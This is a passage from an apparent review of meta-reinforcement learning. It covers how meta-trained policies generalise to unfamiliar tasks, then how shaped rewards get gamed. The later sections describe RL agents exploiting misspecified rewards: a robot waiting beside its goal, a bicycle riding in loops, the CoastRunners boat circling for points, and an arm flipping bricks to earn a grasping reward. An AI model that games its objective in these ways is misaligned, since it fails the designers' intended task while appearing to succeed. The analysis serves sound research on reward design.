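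With fixed weights, RL² and VariBAD lose nearly all the benefit of meta-training. The negative navigation scores probably come from robots that walk to the wrong side of the circle. Standing still at the centre would earn more, because with a radius of 1 the centre is 1 away from every goal, while the left edge is 2 away from a goal at the right edge.

These scores compare each algorithm with its own version trained from scratch, so they do not rank the algorithms by raw return. They also average results over small and large changes. Policies generally transferred better to a neighbouring part of the circle than to the opposite side, and with fixed weights they could partly handle small changes in target velocity.

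Performance on the training tasks does not reveal this loss. In a grid experiment by Lee and Chung, RL² and VariBAD both performed optimally on the training goals, yet VariBAD failed on most of the unseen goals. RL² did fairly well on unseen goals early in meta-training, then got worse as it fitted the training goals more closely.

The loss also depends on whether the new target lies between the training targets or beyond them. *Temporal Consistency Improves Generalization in Contextual Offline Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies policies meta-trained on recorded data. When some of the test settings fell between those seen in training, as in several speed tasks, performance stayed relatively close to its level on familiar tasks. The gap was larger when test settings lay outside the training range, as with new directions for a simulated ant.

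Some recent benchmarks deliberately test only the harder case, where the test tasks fall outside the training range. *Pessimistic Latent Task-aware Optimization for Robust Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains on 20 target velocities from 1.1 to 3.0 and tests on 10 others, from 0.1 to 0.5 and from 3.6 to 4.0. Under its reward function, a policy that ran at 3.0 when the target was 4.0 would lose 1 point per step, plus a small penalty for effort. In another experiment, the training directions are in the rear half of the circle and the test directions are at the front.

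A meta-learned policy can perform worse on tasks near the edge of the training range, even though they are inside it. Lin, Thomas and colleagues (2021), in *Model-based Adversarial Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, trained PEARL on ant tasks with target velocities between −3 and 3 in each of two directions. Because the best achievable return varies with target speed, they measured how far PEARL fell short of it on each task. The shortfall was larger on fast targets than on slow ones. A shift towards fast targets would therefore lower PEARL's average performance even if every task could have occurred in training.

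### Continuing to train on the new task

In meta-learning, an algorithm is *consistent* if it would find the best solution to any test task, given unlimited data and certain assumptions. Researchers usually call MAML consistent because it adapts by gradient descent, as ordinary training does. RL² and VariBAD are inconsistent because nothing guarantees that their fixed weights can represent a new task. Xiong and colleagues note that deep reinforcement learning rarely satisfies the assumptions, even with MAML, so they tested whether the distinction matters in practice.

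Consistency mattered in four of the five tests, where MAML scored between 0.80 and 0.99 while RL² and VariBAD with fixed weights scored at most 0.27. Updating all the weights of an inconsistent policy removed most of its disadvantage. VariBAD then matched or exceeded MAML on every test except the swap between cheetah and ant. Xiong and colleagues conclude that any study of unfamiliar tasks should include updating all the weights as a simple baseline.

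The remedy requires much more training. The experiments allowed 2 million further steps for each new navigation or velocity task with a dense reward, and 5 or 10 million for the harder tests. Two million steps is 20,000 navigation episodes or 10,000 cheetah episodes, whereas RL² and VariBAD normally adapt within a few episodes. The scores therefore show what these policies can eventually reach, but most of the speed that motivated meta-learning may be gone.

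Xiong and colleagues measured learning speed separately, by dividing the steps needed to reach peak performance from scratch by the steps needed from the meta-learned starting point. A value below 1 means that meta-training slowed learning. In dense navigation, RL² and VariBAD had values below 1 on most unfamiliar tasks, while MAML's results were mixed.

For cheetah velocities, they found a rough rule that meta-training tends to help if the midpoint of the new target range is closer to the midpoint of the old range than to zero. For a policy trained on velocities from 1 to 2, the midpoint is 1.5. A test range from 2 to 3 has a midpoint of 2.5, which is 1 away from the old midpoint and 2.5 away from zero, so meta-training should save time. For a policy trained on −3 to −2, the midpoints are 5 apart, so starting from scratch should be faster.

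The distance between test and training tasks does not fully explain how much performance is lost. Policies trained to run at a set speed in one direction transferred well to running as far as possible in the opposite direction. Xiong and colleagues suggest that these policies had learned how to run fast, which both tasks require.

Further training also fails when the robot never receives an informative reward. In sparse navigation, MAML kept exploring in the direction of its training goals. Every reward was 0, so the gradient was 0 for every weight, and 5 million steps of training left the policy unchanged. VariBAD did better because its updates also adjust a network that models the task and another that predicts returns. Those adjustments disturbed its behaviour enough that it sometimes wandered towards the goal by chance, but its average score was only 0.29.

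Xiong and colleagues also resumed meta-training on many tasks from the new range, then tested on others from that range. Relative to meta-training from scratch on the new range, VariBAD scored 0.99 on dense navigation, 0.79 on sparse navigation and 1.05 on cheetah velocity. They suggest that training on varied tasks keeps the network from overfitting to any one of them. This restores fast adaptation, but it requires many tasks from the new range and used as many steps as the original meta-training.

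Someone also has to decide when to start updating. Updating continuously would avoid that decision, but Xiong and colleagues found that it sometimes caused a dip in performance on familiar tasks.

### Refitting a model and relabelling old experience

A robot can reuse much of what it learned about movement when only the reward has changed. Mendonca, Geng and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-Reinforcement Learning Robust to Distributional Shift via Model Identification and Experience Relabeling*, built a method called MIER on this idea. MIER trains a model that predicts the next state and reward, along with a policy that receives a short list of numbers, φ, describing the task. In a new task it works as follows:

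1. Run the existing policy briefly and record the rewards.
2. Adjust φ by gradient descent until the model predicts those rewards better. If necessary, adjust the model's other weights too.
3. Take the transitions stored from all the training tasks and replace their rewards with the model's predictions for the new task.
4. Continue training the policy on this relabelled experience.

Suppose the cheetah took one step at 1.0 metres per second and another at 1.4 when the target was 1.0. The rewards were 0 and −0.4, so the slower step was better. If the target changes to 2.75, the rewards for the same two steps become −1.75 and −1.35, so the faster step is better. The policy can learn this without the cheetah repeating either step.

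Even when step 2 fits the new task well, the policy can fail because the new value of φ may be unlike any it received in training. Relabelling addresses this by training the policy with the new φ.

Mendonca and colleagues tested changes of reward on three sets of tasks:

- **Cheetah-Velocity Medium:** training targets from 0 to 2.5 metres per second, test targets from 2.5 to 3.
- **Cheetah-Velocity Hard:** training targets from 0 to 1.5, with the same test targets.
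- **Ant-Direction:** training directions from three quarters of a circle, test directions from the remaining quarter.

MIER adapted from 200 steps in the cheetah tasks and 400 in the ant task, or one to two episodes. On the medium cheetah task, it matched MQL, an earlier method that reuses old experience by giving more weight to transitions that resemble the new task. MIER earned more reward than every other method on the hard cheetah task, and on Ant-Direction it beat MAML and PEARL by a large margin. All the methods did worse as the test tasks moved further from the training range. Each comparison used three training runs.

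MQL reweights old transitions, while MIER relabels them with new rewards. Reweighting can only emphasise rewards that the robot received, so if no old transition could have occurred in the new task, the correct weight for all of them is zero. Because relabelling replaces the reward, MIER requires only that the tasks share states and actions. In practice it probably also requires the old data to cover useful behaviour. For example, a robot that never ran faster than 1.5 metres per second would have no recorded steps near 2.75 to relabel.

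Mendonca and colleagues tested changes of dynamics separately by reversing the robots' joints. In training, they reversed three of the cheetah's first five joints. At test, they always reversed the sixth joint and two others. MIER did better than PEARL, MAML and a model-based method called GrBAL. On a similar ant task, MIER without relabelling did about as well as PEARL, and relabelling improved it. MIER has to relearn how the robot moves in these tasks, so it relabels the next state as well as the reward. When only the reward changes, it keeps the recorded next states.

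### Updates that make a policy worse

Gradient descent guarantees improvement only if the steps are small enough and the estimated direction is good. MAML typically takes very few steps, and meta-training optimises the average return across tasks after those steps, so adaptation can lower the return on an individual task. Deleu and Bengio examined this problem in *The effects of negative adaptation in model-agnostic meta-learning* (2018).

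A change in the size of the reward is enough to cause it. Take a policy with a single weight θ, and suppose that its return is −k(θ − g)², where g is the best weight for the task. One gradient step of length α gives

θ′ − g = (1 − 2αk)(θ − g)

If every training task has k = 1, a step length of 0.5 takes the policy exactly to g, so meta-training would favour that value if it could choose the step length. Suppose the designer then triples all the rewards at test, so that k = 3. The best weight is unchanged, but the factor becomes 1 − 3 = −2, so the policy overshoots g and ends up twice as far away on the other side. The update quadruples the loss, measured in the new reward, and a second update with the same step length would quadruple it again.

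A smaller step would solve this simple problem, so MAML could still be consistent with a suitable step length and enough data. The example matters when designers rely on one fast update, as MAML's objective encourages. Designers can also normalise the rewards, which would remove the tripling here but not a change in the reward's location.

According to Lee and Chung, MetaGenRL meta-learns the objective that a learning algorithm should optimise, then uses that objective to train a randomly initialised policy on the test task. RL² stores its learning procedure in the same fixed weights that choose its actions, whereas MetaGenRL changes the policy's weights at test, so the policy could learn behaviour that no training task required. It may still fail, because the learned objective may suit only the training tasks. Xiong and colleagues did not test such methods, but they suggest that inconsistency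 may be harder to overcome in a learned objective than in a learned policy.

### Mixing training tasks into new ones

The remaining methods try to prevent the loss during training. Lee and Chung's method, Latent Dynamics Mixture (LDM), creates imaginary tasks from the real ones. It builds on VariBAD, in which a decoder predicts rewards from a list of numbers m that describes the task. LDM takes the descriptions m₁ to m_n of several training tasks and forms a weighted sum:

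m̂ = a₁m₁ + a₂m₂ + … + a_n m_n

The weights sum to 1. The decoder turns m̂ into rewards, and the policy trains on both these and real rewards. Ideally, an equal mixture of "run east" and "run north" becomes "run north-east".

The parameter β controls how far mixtures can extend beyond the training tasks. With β = 1, no weight is negative, so each mixture lies between the training tasks. Larger values allow negative weights. For two tasks, β = 2 can produce weights of 1.3 and −0.3, which place the mixture beyond the first task, on the side away from the second.

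Lee and Chung's main test used a grid with 18 possible goals in training and 27 different ones at test. The agent received 1 for each step at the goal and −0.1 for each step elsewhere, and it had four episodes of 30 steps. LDM reached an average of 19 of the 27 unseen goals over eight training runs. It searched the locations of the training goals first, then the others. From the second episode on, it went directly to the goal if it had already found it.

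Without a change to its training, the decoder could not generate useful tasks, because it learned which cells had held goals and predicted zero reward everywhere else, regardless of the task description m. Lee and Chung therefore hid the cell from the decoder in a random 70% of training cases, so that it had to rely on m.

They also tested LDM on three sets of robot tasks, all of them changes of reward:

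| Task | Training | Test range |
|---|---|---|
| Ant, direction | 0°, 90°, 180°, 270° | 45°, 135°, 225°, 315° |
| Ant, distance of goal | 0 to 1 and 2.5 to 3 | 1 to 2.5 |
| Half-cheetah, velocity | 0 to 0.5 and 3 to 3.5 | 0.5 to 3 |

LDM did better than RL², VariBAD, PEARL and several gradient-based methods on all three. The test tasks in each lie between the training tasks, which suits a method based on mixing. Mendonca and colleagues' cheetah had to run faster than any training target, so the two sets of results do not show which method is better.

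A separate grid test placed goals beyond the training goals. As β increased, LDM did better on these outer goals but worse on the goals in between. A designer setting β therefore has to guess which kind of new task is more likely.

Lee and Chung also trained a VariBAD policy on the training and test tasks together. It did best on all the robot tasks, which suggests that ordinary VariBAD's main weakness was that its range of training tasks was too narrow. No method without access to the test tasks can be expected to match it, because such a method must explore to some extent to discover that the tasks have changed.

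### Seeking out the worst tasks

LDM generates new tasks at random. AdMRL, the method of Lin and colleagues, looks for tasks on which the current system does worst. It assumes that designers know the formula for the reward and that only some of its parameters vary, such as the target velocity. The dynamics stay the same. AdMRL learns a model of those dynamics through repeated rounds:

1. Train a policy for the current task entirely inside the learned model.
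2. Collect real experience on that task, improving both the model and the policy until the policy is nearly optimal.
3. Compare the real returns of the policies from steps 1 and 2. The difference shows how much the model's errors cost.
4. Change the task parameters in the direction that increases this difference, within the permitted range, and start again.

At test time, AdMRL receives the new reward function and trains a policy for it inside the model. Because it does not have to infer the reward from experience, as RL² or PEARL would, a new reward causes trouble only if it leads the robot into states where the model is inaccurate.

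Lin and colleagues trained the ant on target velocities between −3 and 3 in each direction, then tested it on targets outside that range but within the wider square from −5 to 5. AdMRL, which searches for hard training tasks, came much closer to the best achievable returns than two versions of it that drew tasks at random, one uniformly and one from a normal distribution. Its dynamics model also made smaller errors on the test tasks. AdMRL's search had quickly moved to the edge of the training range, while the random versions had concentrated on the middle.

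This comparison isolates the benefit of choosing hard tasks, but Lin and colleagues compared AdMRL with MAML and PEARL only on tasks within the training range. There, AdMRL earned higher returns than both, even before it collected any test data. It used 0.4 or 0.8 million steps of training experience, compared with 2.5 million for PEARL and 80 million for MAML. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the reward function gave AdMRL information that the other two methods could not use.

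### Training for several sizes of change

Preparing for unlikely tasks reduces reward when those tasks do not occur. In *Distributionally Adaptive Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Ajay, Gupta and colleagues analyse this loss in a simple problem. An agent searches one place per episode for a hidden goal and, once it finds the goal, returns there in every later episode. If the agent searches the right place with probability d, its regret, meaning the reward it misses while searching, is 1/d.

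If there are ten possible goal locations, five common and five rare, and the rare ones together account for 2% of training tasks, the best search for this distribution visits each common location with probability 0.175 and each rare one with probability 0.025. Its regret is about 5.7 on a common task and 40 on a rare one, which averages to 6.4 over the training tasks. A search that visits all ten locations with equal probability has a regret of 10 on every task.

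The first search is clearly better while the distribution stays the same. But if half the test tasks have rare goals, its average regret rises to about 22.9 and the equal search is better. If the rare goals never occur in training, the search that is best for training never visits them, so its regret on them is infinite. No single search is best for both distributions, so designers would need to know the size of the change in advance to choose between them.

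Ajay and colleagues' method, DiAMetR, postpones this choice until test time. It first meta-trains an RL² policy and learns a model that generates reward functions like those in training. It then trains several more policies, each on a distribution of generated tasks that shifts towards tasks the policy does badly on. The limit on how far the distribution can shift differs for each policy. At test time, DiAMetR treats the policies as arms of a bandit and chooses among them by Thompson sampling, which runs policies with better returns more often.

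Three of the four test environments changed only the reward, by moving the target of an ant, a robot gripper or an arm that pushes a block. The fourth changed the dynamics by making a simple robot navigate in stronger wind. DiAMetR matched or outperformed RL², VariBAD and HyperX in all four. Its performance fell as the test tasks moved further from the training tasks, but its advantage over the other methods grew. Choosing a policy at test time worked better than fixing a moderate policy in advance, and a policy trained for the largest change did poorly when the actual change was small.

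DiAMetR used 250 meta-episodes, each consisting of several ordinary episodes, to choose a policy for a new distribution. Ajay and colleagues gave the other algorithms the same number for further training, so the comparison is fair in that respect. Once chosen, the policy can adapt to each new task within one meta-episode, so the initial 250 are easier to justify if many tasks will come from the new distribution than if only one will.

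The generated tasks also depend on what the designers expect. For changes of reward, they assumed that the reward is concentrated around one place, which the model estimates by averaging the states where the robot received a reward of 1. This assumption fits the test environments, and DiAMetR did worse with a general-purpose model that lacked it. But if a task had two rewarded places on opposite sides of a room, the average would be in the middle, where there might be no reward.

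### Is meta-learning necessary?

If performance on unfamiliar tasks comes mostly from further training, meta-learning may not be the best preparation for them. *On the Effectiveness of Fine-tuning Versus Meta-reinforcement Learning* (2022) compared three meta-RL algorithms with the simpler procedure of training one policy on many tasks and then continuing to train it on the new task. On tasks with image observations, the simpler procedure performed as well as or better than all three and needed less computation to train. Earlier work on image classification had similar results.

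This result fits what Xiong and colleagues found when they updated all the weights of RL² and VariBAD. Meta-learning is still useful when there is too little time on the new task to fine-tune the weights. For example, a robot that must find its goal within two episodes benefits from a procedure trained to search quickly, as long as the training tasks had the same kind of goal.

The scores from 2020 to 2022 come from small networks and algorithms that researchers have since improved. Researchers report smaller losses with newer methods on the same kinds of task. *Behavior-Invariant Task Representation Learning with Transformer-based World Models for Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents MetaSTAR, which meta-trains on recorded data and practises inside a learned model of the world. On unfamiliar tasks, MetaSTAR reached high returns within the first episode and kept them over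 the next four. CORRO, an older method, did adequately on familiar tasks but much worse on unfamiliar ones.

The most informative recent result, from *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, separates a new reward from new behaviour. The paper tests MetaBFM, which learns part of its task model without any reward. MetaBFM was meta-trained on a simulated walking robot in 10,000 varied environments, with a reward only for walking. It then adapted to other rewards in environments it had not encountered.

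MetaBFM was less successful on Meta-World, a benchmark of tasks for a robot arm. It did about as well as ordinary meta-RL on the 45 training tasks but failed on the five held-out ones. The researchers added a new reward to all 50 environments for reaching a hidden target, which they chose from states the arm had visited while exploring. MetaBFM adapted to this reward in all 50, including the five where it had failed the original task. It could therefore adapt to a new reward when familiar movements were enough to earn it. The held-out tasks also required manipulation skills that training had not covered, so better reward inference alone could not have solved them.

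### What each remedy needs at test

The methods differ most in what they require once the policy meets a new task.

| Remedy | What it needs at test | What designers must anticipate |
|---|---|---|
| Updating all weights | Rewards over millions of steps in Xiong and colleagues' tests | When to start updating, and how the robot will find any reward |
| MIER | Rewards from one or two episodes, plus the stored training data | Training data that covers behaviour useful in the new task |
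| LDM | Rewards from a few episodes, with no weight updates | New tasks that resemble mixtures of training tasks |
| AdMRL | The new reward function itself | The formula for the reward and the range of its parameters |
| DiAMetR | Returns from 250 meta-episodes | The kind of change and its greatest likely size |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning | Rewards for further training | Training tasks that teach skills the new task can reuse |

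Preparing a policy during training works better when test experience is scarce or dangerous and designers can describe the likely changes. Further training suits changes that nobody foresaw, as long as the robot can safely make many mistakes and sometimes receives an informative reward. Designers could also combine the two by preparing a policy with LDM and updating its weights if it still fails.

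All of these remedies depend on a reward that designers trust in the new task. The experiments used the same reward to drive adaptation and to measure the result, so they could not distinguish a policy that did the task from one that earned the same reward in an unintended way. If the test reward is misspecified, a policy that adapts better will also be better at exploiting the mistake.

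## How can a reward based on inverse distance be gamed?

Designers often misspecify a reward by rewarding a robot for getting close to its goal. They do this because random exploration rarely finds a sparse reward. A robot that starts ten cells from its goal and steps left or right at random has a 1 in 1,024 chance of walking straight there. On harder tasks, random exploration may never succeed. In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated arm to pick up a Lego brick and stack it on another. When they rewarded only a completed stack, the arm made no progress, because random movements hardly ever grasp a brick, let alone stack it.

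A reward based on distance to the goal gives the robot feedback from its first step. One obvious formula is inverse distance, 1/d, which rises as the robot approaches. It rises so steeply near the goal that the robot can earn more reward by staying close than by arriving.

### Stopping one step short

Suppose a robot is in a corridor at distance d from the goal. At each step it can move one unit or stay where it is, and it receives a reward of 1/d for its new position. Entering the goal gives a reward of 10 and ends the episode. The discount factor is 0.95. The designer cares only about reaching the goal, so the 1/d term is a shaping reward.

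At d = 1, the robot can enter the goal and collect 10, or it can wait and collect 1 at every step:

1 + 0.95 + 0.95² + … = 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20

Waiting at d = 1 is worth twice as much as stepping to the goal, so the best policy under this reward is to wait there forever. Starting from d = 10, walking to the goal is worth about 8.4, while walking to d = 1 and stopping there is worth about 14.7.

Postponing the bonus by one step reduces its value from 10 to 9.5, a loss of 0.5, but the robot earns 1 for the extra step. The same is true at every later step.

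Some simple precautions do not help. If the designer forbids standing still, the robot can pace between d = 1 and d = 2, which is worth about 14.9. If episodes end after 100 steps, waiting at d = 1 is still worth 19.9. A robot that can tell how much time is left would do slightly better by waiting until the last step to enter the goal.

To make finishing worthwhile, the bonus B has to exceed the value of waiting at the best available place. If d_min is the smallest distance at which the robot can wait, the condition is

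B > (1/d_min) / (1 − γ) = 20/d_min

The flaw gets worse in a finer world, because the bonus must exceed 20 when d_min = 1, 40 when d_min = 0.5, and 200 when d_min = 0.1. If the world is continuous and the robot succeeds by coming within 0.05 of the goal, it can stop just outside that radius, so the bonus has to be about 400. A higher discount factor also raises the requirement, which becomes B > 100/d_min at 0.99.

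Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat's *Reward function and initial values* derives the corresponding rule for a constant reward r at every step. The goal reward must exceed r/(1 − γ), or the best policy will avoid the goal. In the corridor, r becomes 1/d_min, the largest reward the robot can keep collecting.

A bonus that meets this condition in every training task may not meet it in a new one. For example, a bonus of 30 is safe if the robot can never wait closer than 1 to the goal in any training task. In a new task where it can wait at a distance of 0.5, the bonus would need to exceed 40. If the bonus stays at 30, a policy that continues to train on the new task could learn to stop short of the goal, even though it finished every training task.

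Changing the formula can remove this dependence on d_min. A reward of 1/(1 + d) never exceeds 1, so a bonus above 20 is enough however close the robot can get. Alternatively, the designer can let the episode continue after the robot arrives and give at least as much reward per step at the goal as anywhere else, so the robot loses no reward by entering. This takes more training time because a successful robot stays at the goal until the episode ends.

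### Penalising distance and rewarding progress

A designer might instead give a reward of −d at each step, so that waiting lowers the robot's return. Waiting at d = 1 now yields a return of −20 and entering the goal still yields 10, so a robot next to the goal enters it.

The problem arises when the robot starts further from the goal. From d = 10, its rewards on the way to the goal are −9, −8 and so on to −1. With discounting, these add up to about −39.5, and the bonus adds 6.3, for a total of about −33. Suppose falling into a pit next to the starting point ends the episode with no further reward or penalty. Falling in is then worth 0, which is better than walking to the goal.

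In this corridor, a robot four units from the goal would still walk there, because walking is worth about 2.8. From five units, walking is worth about −1.4, so the robot would step into the pit instead. A penalty for falling in prevents this only if it exceeds 33 for a robot starting at d = 10, or about 1,600 for one starting at d = 100. The navigation task of Finn and colleagues, described earlier, used minus the squared distance as its reward but avoided this problem because an episode ended only when the robot reached the goal or ran out of time.

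A third design pays only for progress. Say the robot earns p for each unit it moves closer, and nothing for moving away. From d = 1, it can step back, return and repeat, earning p on every second step. This loop is worth

0.95p / (1 − 0.95²) ≈ 9.7p

Entering the goal gives a return of p + 10. If p is 1, entering gives slightly more than the loop, 11 compared with 9.7. If p is 2, the loop gives more, 19.5 compared with 12. With a discount factor of 0.99, the loop gives more even when p is 1, about 50 compared with 11. A designer who tested only the original setting would conclude that the reward was safe.

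Penalizing each step away from the goal removes most of the reward an agent can gain by looping. Potential-based shaping removes all of it by including the discount factor in the calculation.

### Gaming and local optima

In the corridor, even a perfect learning algorithm would produce a robot that waits. This is gaming in the strict sense, because the best policy under the reward as written fails the task. Distance rewards also cause a different failure, in which the best policy reaches the goal but learning stalls before finding it. The learned policy is then at a *local optimum*, where every small change in behaviour earns less reward. A better learning algorithm can escape a local optimum, but in the corridor it would only learn to wait sooner.

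A wall can cause either failure. Suppose the robot receives −d per step and is in a dead end 2 units from the goal, with a wall in between. If it goes around, it spends 19 steps at 6 units from the goal and enters the goal on the twentieth. At a discount of 0.95, staying in the dead end is worth −40 and going around is worth about −71, so the best policy is to stay. At a discount of 0.99, staying is worth −200 and going around about −96, so the best policy reaches the goal, but each of the learner's first steps out of the dead end lowers its reward.

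Matignon and colleagues observed this kind of trap with a simulated mouse in a 20 × 20 maze. They penalised the mouse by the square of its distance to the goal, ignoring walls. In early trials, it explored enough to leave dead ends. After a few trials, it had learned to value cells near the goal, and its performance got worse because it could leave a dead end only if it happened to make several exploratory moves in a row. They regard the shortest path as the best policy under this reward, but with their discount factor of 0.9, staying in the dead end would be best if the detour were long enough.

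They then tried a bell-shaped reward that was nearly flat far from the goal and rose only near it. When the rise began about ten steps from the goal, the area of higher reward included some dead ends, and performance started to fall after about 80 trials. When the rise began about six steps away, the mouse learned faster than before and its performance did not fall.

They preferred to leave distance out of the reward and use it to set the mouse's initial estimates of how good each action was, with slightly higher estimates near the goal. Experience gradually replaced these estimates, so a misleading estimate about a dead end did no lasting harm.

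### Escaping a local optimum

*Keeping Your Distance* (Trott, Zheng and colleagues, 2019) studied local optima using a reward that prevents the kind of gaming seen in the corridor. The agent is rewarded only at the end of the episode, receiving 1 if it finished close enough to the goal and minus the remaining distance otherwise. A failure can't score above 0, so the best policy reaches the goal whenever the goal is reachable in time.

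Learning still stalled in two mazes. In a 10 × 10 maze, an agent trained on this reward learned to go to a corridor at the top, which was close to the goal but did not lead there. In a U-shaped maze, a simulated ant had to move away from the goal before it could approach it, and it never learned to get past the wall.

In another task, the agent got stuck in a local optimum even though reaching the goal required no detour. It moved around a 13 × 13 grid of pixels, all initially off, and switched pixels on or off to copy a picture. Distance was the number of wrong pixels, so every correct switch brought the agent closer. But most pixels were meant to stay off. If 20 of the 169 should be on, switching a random pixel makes the picture worse about 88% of the time. The agent quickly learned never to switch any. An agent that had to build structures in Minecraft similarly stopped placing blocks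 within about 1,000 episodes.

To fix this, Trott and colleagues developed *Sibling Rivalry*, which runs the same policy twice from the same start towards the same goal. Each run treats the place where the other ended as a place to avoid. A run that fails receives

min(0, −distance to goal + distance to the other run's end)

If both runs end at the same spot, 2 units from the goal, each receives −2. If instead one ends 2 units from the goal and the other 5, with 4 units between them, they receive 0 and −1 respectively. Ending together at a local optimum is therefore worse than spreading out. If both runs reach the goal, each receives 1, so the extra term disappears once the agent has learned the task.

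The method also uses the closer run to update the weights only if that run reached the goal or the two runs ended within a chosen distance ε of each other. Always including the closer run would keep reinforcing the run nearest to the local optimum.

The table compares Sibling Rivalry with three alternatives. *Hindsight replay* learns from a failed run by treating the place the agent reached as the goal. *Curiosity* rewards the agent for observations it predicts badly. Both use the sparse reward instead of the distance reward. Each method had five training runs in the two mazes and the pixel task.

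| Task | Distance reward alone | With Sibling Rivalry | Hindsight replay | Curiosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point maze | 0 of 5 runs found the goal | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Ant maze | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5, with low final performance | 2 of 5 |
| Pixel picture | No progress | Learned the task | Learned quickly | Failed |
| Minecraft building | Stopped placing blocks | Built accurately, with many exact matches | Not tested | Not tested |

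Five runs are too few to estimate success rates precisely, but the difference between 0 and 5 successes in both mazes is hard to attribute to chance. The pixel result is less favourable to Sibling Rivalry because hindsight replay also solved that task, without any distance reward.

The method depends on a good choice of ε. In the point maze, low values made the agent explore too much and approach the goal slowly, while high values returned it to the corridor at the top. Trott and colleagues also tested U-shaped mazes of different lengths, and in the longest, almost every position scored worse than the local optimum and only a carefully chosen ε worked. The paper was published at NeurIPS 2019, whose reviewers found the method simple and effective but somewhat heuristic, with unclear limits.

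Sibling Rivalry would not help with the corridor, because it assumes that reaching the goal is the best outcome under the written reward and changes only how the agent searches for that outcome. If the agent gets more reward by waiting outside the goal than by entering it, the designer has to change the reward.

### A bicycle that rides in circles

One of the best-known examples of a loop comes from *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998), in which Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and then ride it to a goal.

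*Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel* (Randløv, 1998), a Danish magazine article, describes an agent that learned to balance a bicycle using only a penalty for falling over. The agent controlled the force on the handlebars and how far the rider leaned. On average, it fell about 500 times before it could stay upright for 1,000 seconds. The reward does not favour any direction, so riding in circles is as good as riding straight.

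The agent needed more guidance to ride to a goal. According to later accounts of the experiment, it received a reward whenever it got closer to the goal but no penalty for riding away, so it rode in a stable loop.

Suppose the goal is 1,000 metres away and the bicycle rides in a circle 50 metres across. On each lap it gets about 50 metres closer to the goal, then about 50 metres further away. If the reward counts only movement towards the goal, 21 laps earn more than riding straight there, and the bicycle can keep circling. A loop may also be easier to learn, because the agent can hold one steady lean without having to navigate.

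The remedy is therefore to penalise the agent as much for each metre of retreat as it is rewarded for each metre of approach, so that a full lap earns nothing. A more recent bicycle controller, trained in simulation and then transferred to real hardware, is rewarded for balancing and for matching a target speed and steering direction, so progress does not accumulate from lap to lap.

### A boat that never finishes the race

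OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that played CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Most people would say the aim is to finish the race quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect progress in the race and used it as the reward.

The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and repeatedly hit three targets, timing each lap to reach them just after they reappeared. The boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but the agent's average score was 20% higher than that of human players. OpenAI adds that this strategy scored higher than anyone could by completing the course normally. A better learning algorithm therefore would not have sent the boat to the finish line, which makes this a clear case of gaming.

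DeepMind (2020) presents the points for hitting targets as a shaping reward that changed the best policy. This describes their effect well, but OpenAI's account suggests a slightly different mistake. The researchers used the game's own score in place of a reward for finishing, rather than adding the points to such a reward. As with the bicycle, the agent could collect a reward for partial progress again and again.

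OpenAI proposed three remedies but did not report trying any of them on the boat. The agent could imitate human players, who nearly always try to finish the race. People could rate its episodes, and even a few ratings might have been enough to stop the circling. Or the agent could learn from many similar games that racing games usually reward finishing, and expect the same of this one.

The last proposal resembles meta-learning, and OpenAI points out how it could fail. An agent trained on many racing games in which leaving the road carries only a small penalty might generalize that leaving the road is unimportant, even in a new setting where it is much more dangerous.

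### An arm that will not let go

Popov and colleagues gave the most detailed account of building a distance reward for a robot. After the sparse reward failed, they divided stacking into stages and paid more for each one:

- **Reaching:** up to 0.125, rising as the fingers approach the first brick.
- **Grasping:** 0.25 when the brick is at least 3 centimetres above the table.
- **Carrying:** from 0.25 to 0.5, rising as the held brick approaches the place where it should go.
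- **Stacking:** 1 when the bricks are stacked.

Unlike 1/d, the distance terms all have an upper limit. A completed stack also earns a higher reward than any earlier stage. Successful policies collected returns above 100 in 150-step episodes, so the reward evidently continued after the stack was complete, which removes the incentive to stop before finishing the stack.

In one of three failures with earlier versions of the reward, the arm flipped the brick over without grasping it. The grasping reward measured height from the wrong point on the brick, so flipping the brick was enough to earn the reward. In another, the arm grasped the brick in a way that made stacking impossible, because the grasping reward did not depend on whether the grip was useful later.

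In the remaining case, the arm held the brick but did not stack it, because the grasping reward would stop before the stacking reward began. Using the values in the final design, suppose the arm earns 0.5 per step for holding the brick in position, while stacking means five steps without reward followed by 1 per step. With 100 steps left, holding on earns 50 and a successful stack earns 95, before discounting. But if the arm succeeds only 40% of the time and earns nothing after a failure, trying to stack earns 38 on average. Holding on therefore earns more until the arm gets better at stacking, which requires practice.

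This failure lies between gaming and a local optimum. Under these values, a skilled arm earns the most by stacking, so the reward is not wrong in the way the corridor's is. But an arm that drops most bricks earns more by holding on. If the stacking reward were smaller or came later, holding on could be the best policy for a skilled arm too.

Popov and colleagues compared several combinations of the reward stages rather than describing a separate repair for each failure. With rewards only for grasping and stacking, the arm learned to grasp, but slowly. Adding a reward for reaching made it learn to grasp sooner, but it still did not progress to stacking. It learned the whole task only when the reward also guided the brick towards its place, and it then needed fewer than 10 million steps of experience. In a test from 1,000 random starting positions, a trained policy stacked the bricks 95.5%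 of the time.

They also avoided shaping entirely by starting episodes at random points along successful attempts, sometimes with the brick already in the gripper or almost in place. The arm could then find the sparse reward by chance from a nearby position and gradually learn to reach it from further away. With only the reward for a completed stack, the arm learned the task in every training run within 1 million steps, or less than an hour on 16 simulated robots.

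Spreading the starting positions along the whole attempt was important. When episodes began either with both bricks on the table or with one in the gripper, the sparse reward still produced no learning. The method also needs successful attempts from which to take starting positions. Popov and colleagues got theirs from a controller they had already trained, and suggest that a human demonstrator could provide them on a real robot.

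## When does shaping leave the best behaviour unchanged?

A distance reward changes the best policy when some policies collect more of it than others, as waiting beside the goal did in the corridor. If every policy earned the same total shaping reward, the designer could add that reward without changing which policy is best. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) gives a formula for a shaping reward with this property.

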